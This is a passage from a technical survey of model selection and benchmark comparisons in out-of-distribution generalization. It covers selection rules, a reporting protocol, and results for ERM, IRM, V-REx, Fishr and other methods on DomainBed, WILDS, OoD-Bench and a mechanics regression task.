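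Without the accuracy limit, choosing by calibration error picked the untrained network in about 95% of the OfficeHome runs, with a test accuracy near 2%, because a network that guesses among 65 classes with low confidence is well calibrated. But a limit of half a point would exclude every shape model on Colored MNIST. Setting the limit therefore requires guessing how much accuracy the shortcut contributes in training, which can't be determined from the validation data.

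Liu and colleagues also prove that no rule based only on the training environments always finds the best model. If two checkpoints disagree on an input, there are two possible test environments that contain only that input, each labeled as one of the checkpoints predicts. Any rule that picks one checkpoint is wrong in one of these environments. The result does not exclude rules that work for a restricted set of shifts.

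### Unlabelled test data and agreement between models

Selecting a model when unlabelled inputs from the test environment are available is a different problem, called unsupervised domain adaptation, and it allows other rules. A common one uses an environment classifier, as in DISDE, to weight the validation examples so that their input distribution matches that of the test environment. Under covariate shift, the weighted accuracy estimates the test accuracy.

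Under concept shift, reweighting the validation data can make the choice of model worse. The shape and colour bits agree in 67.5% of the pooled training cases and in 30% of the test cases. After the validation data are reweighted so that the bits agree in 30% of cases, the colour rule has a validation accuracy of 74% and the shape rule 53%, which widens the colour rule's lead from 10 points to 21. Their true test accuracies are 10% for the colour rule and 75% for the shape rule.

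Agreement between models is another signal that needs no labels. If a colour model and a shape model agree on 67.5% of the validation inputs but only 30% of the test inputs, at least one of them has become much less accurate. If the shape model's error rate is still 0.25, an agreement of 30% implies that the colour model's is now 0.9. If the colour model's is still 0.15, the shape model's must be 0.79. The unlabelled data fit both explanations, so choosing between them depends on which feature the user believes to be stable. Two models that both follow colour agree everywhere, so their agreement is not evidence of accuracy.

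A method can also use test inputs to adapt the model. In the comparison by Ramé and colleagues, ARM, which adapts at test time, was the only method clearly above 52% under training-domain selection, with 56.2%.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also mention tuning on all the environments of a different dataset. This is legitimate but works only if the datasets are related.

### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still disagree about which selection rule to report. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) keeps training-domain validation to avoid leaking test information, but questions whether it is the best guide and calls better selection a fundamental research problem. The 2026 experiments by Liu and colleagues also start from training-domain validation. *Moment Alignment* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports test-domain selection in its main text and training-domain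 selection in an appendix. For lack of time and resources, it tries five settings per method instead of the 20 that DomainBed recommends.

Supporters of test-domain selection, including Ramé and colleagues, argue that nobody would deploy a model without checking it on at least a few labelled examples from its new environment. Ramé and colleagues add that the right amount of invariance depends on the test environment. A small $\lambda$ is better if the shortcut still holds there.

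A few labels from the test environment would be enough to choose between a colour model and a shape model on Colored MNIST. Of 20 labelled test images, the colour model gets about two right and the shape model about 15. But the benchmark uses 20% of the test environment, which is about 4,700 labelled images, since the 70,000 images are divided evenly among three environments. Someone with that many labels could train on them, for instance by refitting the last layer, and a fair comparison would include this option. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz similarly say that collecting a small labelled set would be the easiest solution for cartoons.

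### A protocol

1. Fix the search budget before training. Write down the ranges for $\lambda$, the warm-up and the learning rate, and the number of random settings. Give ERM the same number.
2. At each checkpoint, record accuracy and calibration error on held-out data from every training environment, alongside the risks and penalties already tracked for tuning.
3. Choose the selection rule in advance. With three or more training environments that differ in the way the test environment is likely to differ, leave one out. With two, use the penalty or the calibration error, and state how much validation accuracy the chosen model may give up.
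4. Repeat the whole search, including the selection, at least three times with new random settings, as DomainBed does, and report the spread. Repeating only the best run with new seeds hides the luck of the search.
5. Report the result under every rule tried, and compare methods only under the same rule. On Colored MNIST, ERM with training-domain selection against Fishr with test-domain selection would show a gain of 17 points, of which 6 come from the rule.
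6. State whether anyone saw test data before the final evaluation. If so, give the number of labelled examples, the number of times they were used and whether they determined when training stopped, and add a baseline that trains on the same examples.

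## What head-to-head comparisons show

When every method gets the same data and search budget, the penalties beat ERM by a wide margin on Colored MNIST and on some simulated problems. On most real datasets the gains are below two points, and on a few the penalties do far worse than ERM. A comparison deserves more weight if the people who ran it weren't promoting their own method and if they tuned ERM as carefully as the other methods.

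### DomainBed

DomainBed covers seven image datasets: Colored MNIST, Rotated MNIST (digits turned by six different angles), PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome, Terra Incognita and DomainNet, which has 345 classes in styles from photographs to quick sketches. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used it to compare ERM with eight other methods, drawing 20 random hyperparameter settings for each method and held-out environment. They repeated the whole study three times with new settings, initial weights and data splits, so the error bars include variation from the hyperparameter search. In total, they trained 45,900 networks. They proposed no new method, and both had co-written the paper on IRM, one of the eight.

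In Search of Lost Domain Generalization, the 2020 paper that introduced DomainBed, concluded that carefully implemented ERM matched or beat the best methods on every dataset. Its ERM also scored higher than the best results it lists from earlier papers: 85.7% against 84.5% on PACS, 77.4% against 75.9% on VLCS, and 67.5% against 65.5% on OfficeHome. Most earlier work on PACS and VLCS had used ResNet-18, which is smaller than DomainBed's ResNet-50. DomainBed also trains on randomly cropped, flipped and recoloured images, and turns one in ten grey. Some of the gains over ERM in earlier papers therefore probably came from comparing against a weak version of it. DomainBed doesn't augment the two MNIST datasets this way, because turning the digits grey would remove the colour shortcut by hand.

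Ramé and colleagues later published a larger table of 18 methods. They were promoting Fishr, but they gave ERM the same 20 draws of settings and the same number of training steps. They used test-domain data to choose all settings. The last column averages the five datasets other than Colored MNIST and DomainNet.

| Method | All seven | Colored MNIST | DomainNet | Other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
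| ERM | 68.7% | 57.8% | 41.3% | 76.3% |
| Group DRO | 67.9% | 61.1% | 33.4% | 76.2% |
| IRM | 66.9% | 67.7% | 28.0% | 74.5% |
| V-REx | 68.2% | 67.0% | 30.1% | 76.1% |
| AND-mask | 67.5% | 58.6% | 37.9% | 75.2% |
| Fish | 69.1% | 61.8% | 43.4% | 75.7% |
| CORAL | 69.2% | 58.6% | 41.8% | 76.8% |
| Fishr | 70.8% | 68.8% | 41.8% | 76.9% |

CORAL penalizes the squared distance between the covariance matrices of the network's features in different environments, and DomainBed's version also matches the features' means. Both penalties ignore the labels, so CORAL does little for Colored MNIST. In the two-bit example, a representation that keeps only the colour bit has mean 0 and variance 1 in both training environments, and so does one that keeps only the shape bit. CORAL's penalty is therefore zero for both, and the colour bit gives the lower training error.

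Averaged over all seven datasets, Fishr leads CORAL by 1.6 points. Without Colored MNIST, the averages are 71.1% for Fishr, 71.0% for CORAL and 70.5% for ERM, so this one synthetic dataset accounts for nearly all of Fishr's lead over CORAL and about three quarters of its lead over ERM. If the published standard errors are independent, the remaining 0.6-point lead over ERM is about four standard errors, while the 0.1-point lead over CORAL is less than one. Standard errors from three repetitions are rough, but Fishr's small advantage over ERM is probably real when settings are chosen using test labels. About half of that advantage comes from OfficeHome, where Fishr gained 1.8 points over ERM and CORAL gained 2.0.

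Whether V-REx beats ERM depends on which datasets go into the average. V-REx is 2.1 points behind without Colored MNIST, 1.3 points ahead without DomainNet, and 0.2 points behind without either. On DomainNet it scored 30.1% with a standard error of 3.7 points, while ERM scored 41.3% with a standard error of 0.1. V-REx with a penalty weight near zero is almost the same as ERM, so a search that included enough small weights would have come close to ERM's score. The shortfall therefore depends partly on how often 20 random draws include a harmless setting. The penalty can do this much damage probably because photographs are easier to classify than rough sketches, and V-REx penalizes the resulting difference in risk.

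Average ranks hide losses of this size. V-REx has a better median rank than ERM (5 versus 8 among the 18 methods) despite its lower average accuracy, because a loss of 11 points on one dataset lowers its rank no more than a loss of two.

### WILDS

WILDS is a collection of datasets with shifts that arose in practice, for example from a change of hospital, country or camera. Chen and colleagues tested their own methods, PAIR and IRMX, on six of them. They followed the configurations of earlier WILDS studies, which does not guarantee that every method got an equal hyperparameter search. In the table, higher is better throughout, and the ± figures are the reported uncertainties.

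| Dataset and measure | ERM | Group DRO | V-REx | Fish | IRMX | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 (tumour tissue), average accuracy | 70.3 ± 6.4 | 68.4 ± 7.3 | 71.5 ± 8.3 | 74.3 ± 7.7 | 67.0 ± 6.6 | 74.0 ± 7.0 |
| CivilComments (toxic comments), worst-group accuracy | 56.0 ± 3.6 | 70.0 ± 2.0 | 64.9 ± 1.2 | 73.9 ± 0.2 | 74.3 ± 0.8 | 75.2 ± 0.7 |
| FMoW (satellite images), worst-region accuracy | 32.3 ± 1.3 | 30.8 ± 0.8 | 27.2 ± 0.8 | 34.6 ± 0.5 | 33.7 ± 0.8 | 35.5 ± 1.1 |
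| iWildCam (camera traps), macro F1 | 30.8 ± 1.3 | 23.8 ± 2.0 | 27.6 ± 0.7 | 24.8 ± 0.7 | 26.6 ± 0.9 | 27.9 ± 0.7 |
| PovertyMap (wealth from satellite images), worst correlation | 0.45 ± 0.06 | 0.39 ± 0.06 | 0.40 ± 0.06 | 0.43 ± 0.05 | 0.45 ± 0.04 | 0.47 ± 0.06 |
| RxRx1 (microscope images of cells), average accuracy | 29.9 ± 0.4 | 23.0 ± 0.3 | 7.5 ± 0.8 | 10.1 ± 1.5 | 28.7 ± 0.2 | 28.8 ± 0.1 |

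Macro F1 combines precision and recall for each species and then averages over species, so rare animals count as much as common ones.

PAIR has the best average rank of the nine methods tested, 2.17 against 4.50 for ERM. If a difference counts as clear only when the methods' intervals do not overlap, PAIR is clearly better than ERM on CivilComments and FMoW, worse on iWildCam and RxRx1, and tied on the other two datasets. Fish has the same record. V-REx is clearly better than ERM on one dataset and worse on three, while Group DRO and IRMX are each better on one and worse on two. On Camelyon17, every interval is wider than the largest gap between methods, so these results can't be used to rank the methods.

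The collapse of V-REx (7.5) and IRMv1 (8.2) on RxRx1 probably has more to do with tuning than with the penalties. IRMX, which adds the two penalties together, scored 28.7. If the penalties were harmful at any weight, their sum would be harmful too.

CivilComments is the one dataset on which every method in the table beats ERM. Unlike the others, it tests subpopulation shift, the case group DRO was designed for. The score is the accuracy in the worst of several groups of comments, defined by the label and the identities mentioned, and all these groups also occur in training. Some of group DRO's 14-point gain may come from drawing more examples from small groups, since balanced sampling came close to group DRO on Waterbirds. PAIR, IRMX and Fish still scored about four to five points higher than group DRO.

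### OoD-Bench

Ye and colleagues compared 16 methods on datasets they had sorted into diversity shift and correlation shift. They proposed a way to measure shifts but no training method. As in DomainBed, they tried 20 random hyperparameter settings for each method on each dataset and ran the search three times. They used a ResNet-18 because they expected smaller models to show larger differences between methods.

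Each method gets +1 for every dataset where its accuracy is above ERM's error bar, −1 for every dataset where it is below, and 0 otherwise. The table gives the two total scores and the accuracy on five of the seven datasets.

| Method | Score, diversity shift | PACS | Terra Incognita | Score, correlation shift | Colored MNIST | CelebA | NICO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0 | 81.5% | 42.6% | 0 | 29.9% | 87.2% | 72.1% |
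| V-REx | −1 | 81.8% | 40.7% | +1 | 56.3% | 87.3% | 71.5% |
| Group DRO | −1 | 80.4% | 36.8% | +1 | 32.5% | 87.5% | 71.0% |
| IRM | −1 | 81.1% | 42.0% | 0 | 60.2% | 85.4% | 73.3% |
| IGA | 0 | 80.9% | 41.3% | −1 | 29.7% | 86.2% | 71.0% |
| AND-mask | −2 | 79.5% | 39.8% | −2 | 27.2% | 86.2% | 71.2% |
| CORAL | 0 | 81.6% | 38.3% | −1 | 30.0% | 86.3% | 70.8% |

No method beat ERM under both kinds of shift. Under diversity shift, the methods that beat ERM were RSC, which hides the features the network relies on most (+2); MMD, which matches the distribution of features across environments (+2); and SagNet, which discourages reliance on image style (+1). All three had negative scores under correlation shift, where only V-REx and group DRO had positive scores. Those two had negative scores under diversity shift. In 2026, *Rethinking GA2Ms* called the distinction between these two kinds of shift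 particularly useful.

The scores are easy to overinterpret. ERM's error bar on PACS is 0.0, so CORAL gained a point there for being 0.1 percentage points better, while on Terra Incognita it lost only one point for being 4.3 worse. Group DRO's positive score under correlation shift comes entirely from Colored MNIST, where its accuracy of 32.5% is still well below the 50% expected by chance with two classes. V-REx's positive score comes from the same dataset. On CelebA and NICO, the more realistic cases of correlation shift, V-REx and ERM are indistinguishable.

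Ye and colleagues similarly conclude that current methods are still largely vulnerable to spurious correlations, and they say their score does not prove that one method is better than another. They chose settings using test-domain data for Colored MNIST and CelebA, training-domain data for PACS, OfficeHome and Terra Incognita, and a separate validation environment for Camelyon17 and NICO. V-REx's one large gain therefore comes from a dataset where test labels were used to choose settings.

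IGA reached 29.7% on Colored MNIST, far below the 62.0% that Koyama and Yamaguchi measured with full batches, so batch size may explain the difference.

### A regression problem from mechanics

The comparisons so far mostly involve classification. *Towards Out of Distribution Generalization for Problems in Mechanics* (Yuan, Park and Lejeune, 2022) compares ERM, IRM, V-REx and IGA on a regression problem and proposes no method of its own. Each input is a handwritten digit or letter turned into a block of material, in which the inked pixels are $s$ times as stiff as the background. The network predicts how much energy the block stores when stretched in both directions.

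Both training environments have stiff ink, with $s=100$ and $s=90$. The test environments continue in the same direction:

- At $s=75$ and $s=50$ the digit still behaves almost like a rigid body. Yuan and colleagues call this covariate shift.
- At $s=25$ and $s=10$ the digit itself deforms, which changes how the block stores energy. They call this mechanism shift.
- In a separate problem with $s=100$ throughout, they selected blocks so that total stiffness correlates with the energy, positively in a training environment of 9,800 examples and negatively in one of 200. They call this sampling bias.

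A simulation computes the energy from the stiffness map, so the same input always has the same label and $P(Y\mid X)$ is the same in every environment. All three problems are therefore covariate shift in the sense used here. The labels also have no noise, which removes the main cause of failure for V-REx.

Yuan and colleagues trained each model from 15 random starts and averaged the 15 predictions. The table gives the root mean squared error in the last of the test environments with fixed $s$ or bias, for ERM and for whichever penalty did best.

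| Problem | Data | Network | ERM | Best penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift, s = 50 | Digits | Fully connected | 92.5 | 44.2 (IRM) |
| Covariate shift, s = 50 | Digits | Convolutional | 35.8 | 7.9 (V-REx) |
| Covariate shift, s = 50 | Letters | Convolutional | 162.5 | 54.3 (IGA) |
| Mechanism shift, s = 10 | Digits | Convolutional | 31.2 | 10.6 (V-REx) |
| Mechanism shift, s = 10 | Letters | Convolutional | 223.0 | 31.5 (IGA) |
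| Sampling bias, strongest | Digits | Fully connected | 26.6 | 15.9 (IGA) |
| Sampling bias, strongest | Digits | Convolutional | 10.9 | 10.1 (IGA) |

The "best penalty" column is optimistic because it shows the penalty that turned out best in the results, but all three penalties beat ERM in every test environment with covariate or mechanism shift. These are by far the largest gains in any comparison here outside Colored MNIST, though ERM's errors were also extremely large. At $s=50$ the energies of the digit blocks have a standard deviation of 45, so the fully connected network trained with ERM, with an error of 92.5, did about twice as badly as always predicting the average. The best penalty only brought this network's error down to about that of the constant prediction. The convolutional network with V-REx made useful predictions, with an error of 7.9.

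Yuan and colleagues tuned the penalties as a user would have to, choosing the weight and starting time on held-out data from the training environments without looking at the test environments. They also excluded weights so small that the training curve looked like ERM's, which kept the search from selecting a penalty that does nothing. The search was less fair to ERM, which had no settings to tune because they fixed the learning rate and number of steps for every method. The fully connected network trained with ERM had an error of 2.0 on the training digits and 20.9 on the validation digits, a sign of overfitting. Weight decay or earlier stopping might have given ERM some of the improvement that the penalties produced.

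Sampling bias was the hardest problem for the penalties, and with the convolutional network they were barely better than ERM. One environment had 160 training examples and the other 7,840. Comparing the two environments is the only way to tell that total stiffness is spurious, and a risk or gradient estimated from 160 examples is noisy.

The chosen penalty weights for V-REx were between 0.01 and 1, compared with tens or far higher on Colored MNIST. The squared errors here run into the hundreds, so a small weight has a large effect.

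Yuan and colleagues found that IGA performed best overall but required the most computation, because it needs the gradient for every weight. They suggest IGA for small datasets and V-REx for large ones that need deeper networks.

### Tables, text and pretrained networks

Tabular data is a natural test for V-REx because concept shift is common in it, but V-REx and ERM were nearly tied on the company data. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) provides a benchmark for running the comparison on tabular data. It compares 19 methods, including V-REx, IRM, group DRO (with domains as the groups), CORAL, MMD and DANN, along with standard tabular models that have no protection against shift.

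The evidence for text comes mainly from subpopulation shifts, where the test data contain only groups that also occur in training. Group DRO did best on MultiNLI in the experiments by Idrissi and colleagues, and the WILDS figures for CivilComments also show large gains over ERM. *Rethinking GA2Ms* points to two benchmarks for broader shifts in language: GLUE-X, which tests language models on datasets chosen to differ from their training data, and BOSS, which measures the distance between two text datasets by the similarity of their sentences.

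The choice of network can matter much more than the choice of penalty. On Camelyon17, ERM's accuracy is 24 points higher in OoD-Bench (94.7%) than in the WILDS table (70.3%), while no penalty in the WILDS table gained more than 4 points over ERM. All 16 methods in OoD-Bench scored between 91.2% and 95.5% there. OoD-Bench started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, and differences in pretraining, architecture and image augmentation probably explain most of the 24-point gap. In the 2025 comparison by the developers of CMA, a rival method, Fishr's average gain over ERM outside Colored MNIST was about the same with a small pretrained vision transformer as with a ResNet-50.

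### Why the gains are small

Three explanations are plausible, and the results partly separate them.

#### The wrong kind of shift

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz observe that in every DomainBed dataset except Colored MNIST, the domain changes the images but probably carries no information about how an image relates to its label. If so, there may be no shortcut for a penalty to remove. The table of Ramé and colleagues supports this. On the five datasets other than Colored MNIST and DomainNet, V-REx averaged 76.1% and ERM 76.3%. Poor selection cannot explain this tie, because the settings were chosen by test-domain performance. V-REx does help on Colored MNIST, but the gain shows up only with test-domain selection.

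But the kind of shift does not fully explain the results. CelebA and NICO contain correlation shift, and V-REx gained nothing on them. The mechanics problems contain covariate shift, yet V-REx cut the convolutional network's error on the digit data by a factor of 2.6 to 5.6 when the stiffness of the ink changed. The test environments there extend the difference between the training environments in the same direction, which may matter more than whether the shift is covariate or concept shift. In PACS, by contrast, a new drawing style does not continue the difference between photographs and cartoons.

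#### Too few environments

PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome and Terra Incognita each have four domains, so a model trains on three. Three risks or three gradients are little evidence of how a feature behaves in general, and a spurious feature can easily have the same relation to the label in all three domains.

More environments alone do not fix this. DomainNet has five training environments, and V-REx and IRM did worst there. iWildCam has 243 training cameras, and ERM beat V-REx, Fish, IRMX and PAIR on it. The mechanics problems had only two training environments. These datasets differ in many other ways, so experiments that change only the number of environments are better evidence. In the CdSprites-N experiments by Shi and colleagues, adding environments helped Fish at first, but once there were 40, ERM learned shape too and Fish was unnecessary.

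#### Selection noise

Small gains are hard to distinguish from chance variation in the hyperparameter search. Chen and colleagues also ran ERM and Fishr on PACS with DomainBed's protocol and test-domain selection, and got averages of 84.8% for ERM and 87.5% for Fishr. Ramé and colleagues reported 86.7% and 86.9%. Fishr's gain over ERM is thus 2.7 points in one paper and 0.2 in the other. Most of this discrepancy comes from ERM, whose score differs by 1.9 points between the papers, more than most differences between methods in such tables.

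The selection rule changes the scores even more. On Terra Incognita, Chen and colleagues selected models with training-domain data and got average scores of 46.4% for ERM, 46.7% for group DRO, 44.9% for IRMv1 and 47.0% for Fishr. Ramé and colleagues selected with test-domain data and got 53.0%, 52.4%, 50.5% and 53.6%, in the same order. The change of rule, together with other differences between the two runs, raised each method's score by about six points, but Fishr's lead over ERM was 0.6 points in both.

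Test-domain selection also favours methods whose results vary more between hyperparameter settings. If test accuracies are normally distributed across settings, the best of 20 draws is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. Suppose ERM's settings average 65% with a standard deviation of 1 point, while a penalty's average 64% with a standard deviation of 2, because its weight and starting time vary as well. The best of 20 then averages about 66.9% for ERM and 67.7% for the penalty, even though the penalty's mean is a point lower. A user with labels from the test environment can get this gain, but without them the expected accuracy is closer to 64%.

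DomainBed's three repetitions are too few to detect gains of half a point. A standard error of 0.3 points from three repetitions implies a standard deviation of about 0.5 points between repetitions. Each method would then need about nine repetitions of the whole search for a 0.5-point difference between two methods to equal two standard errors.
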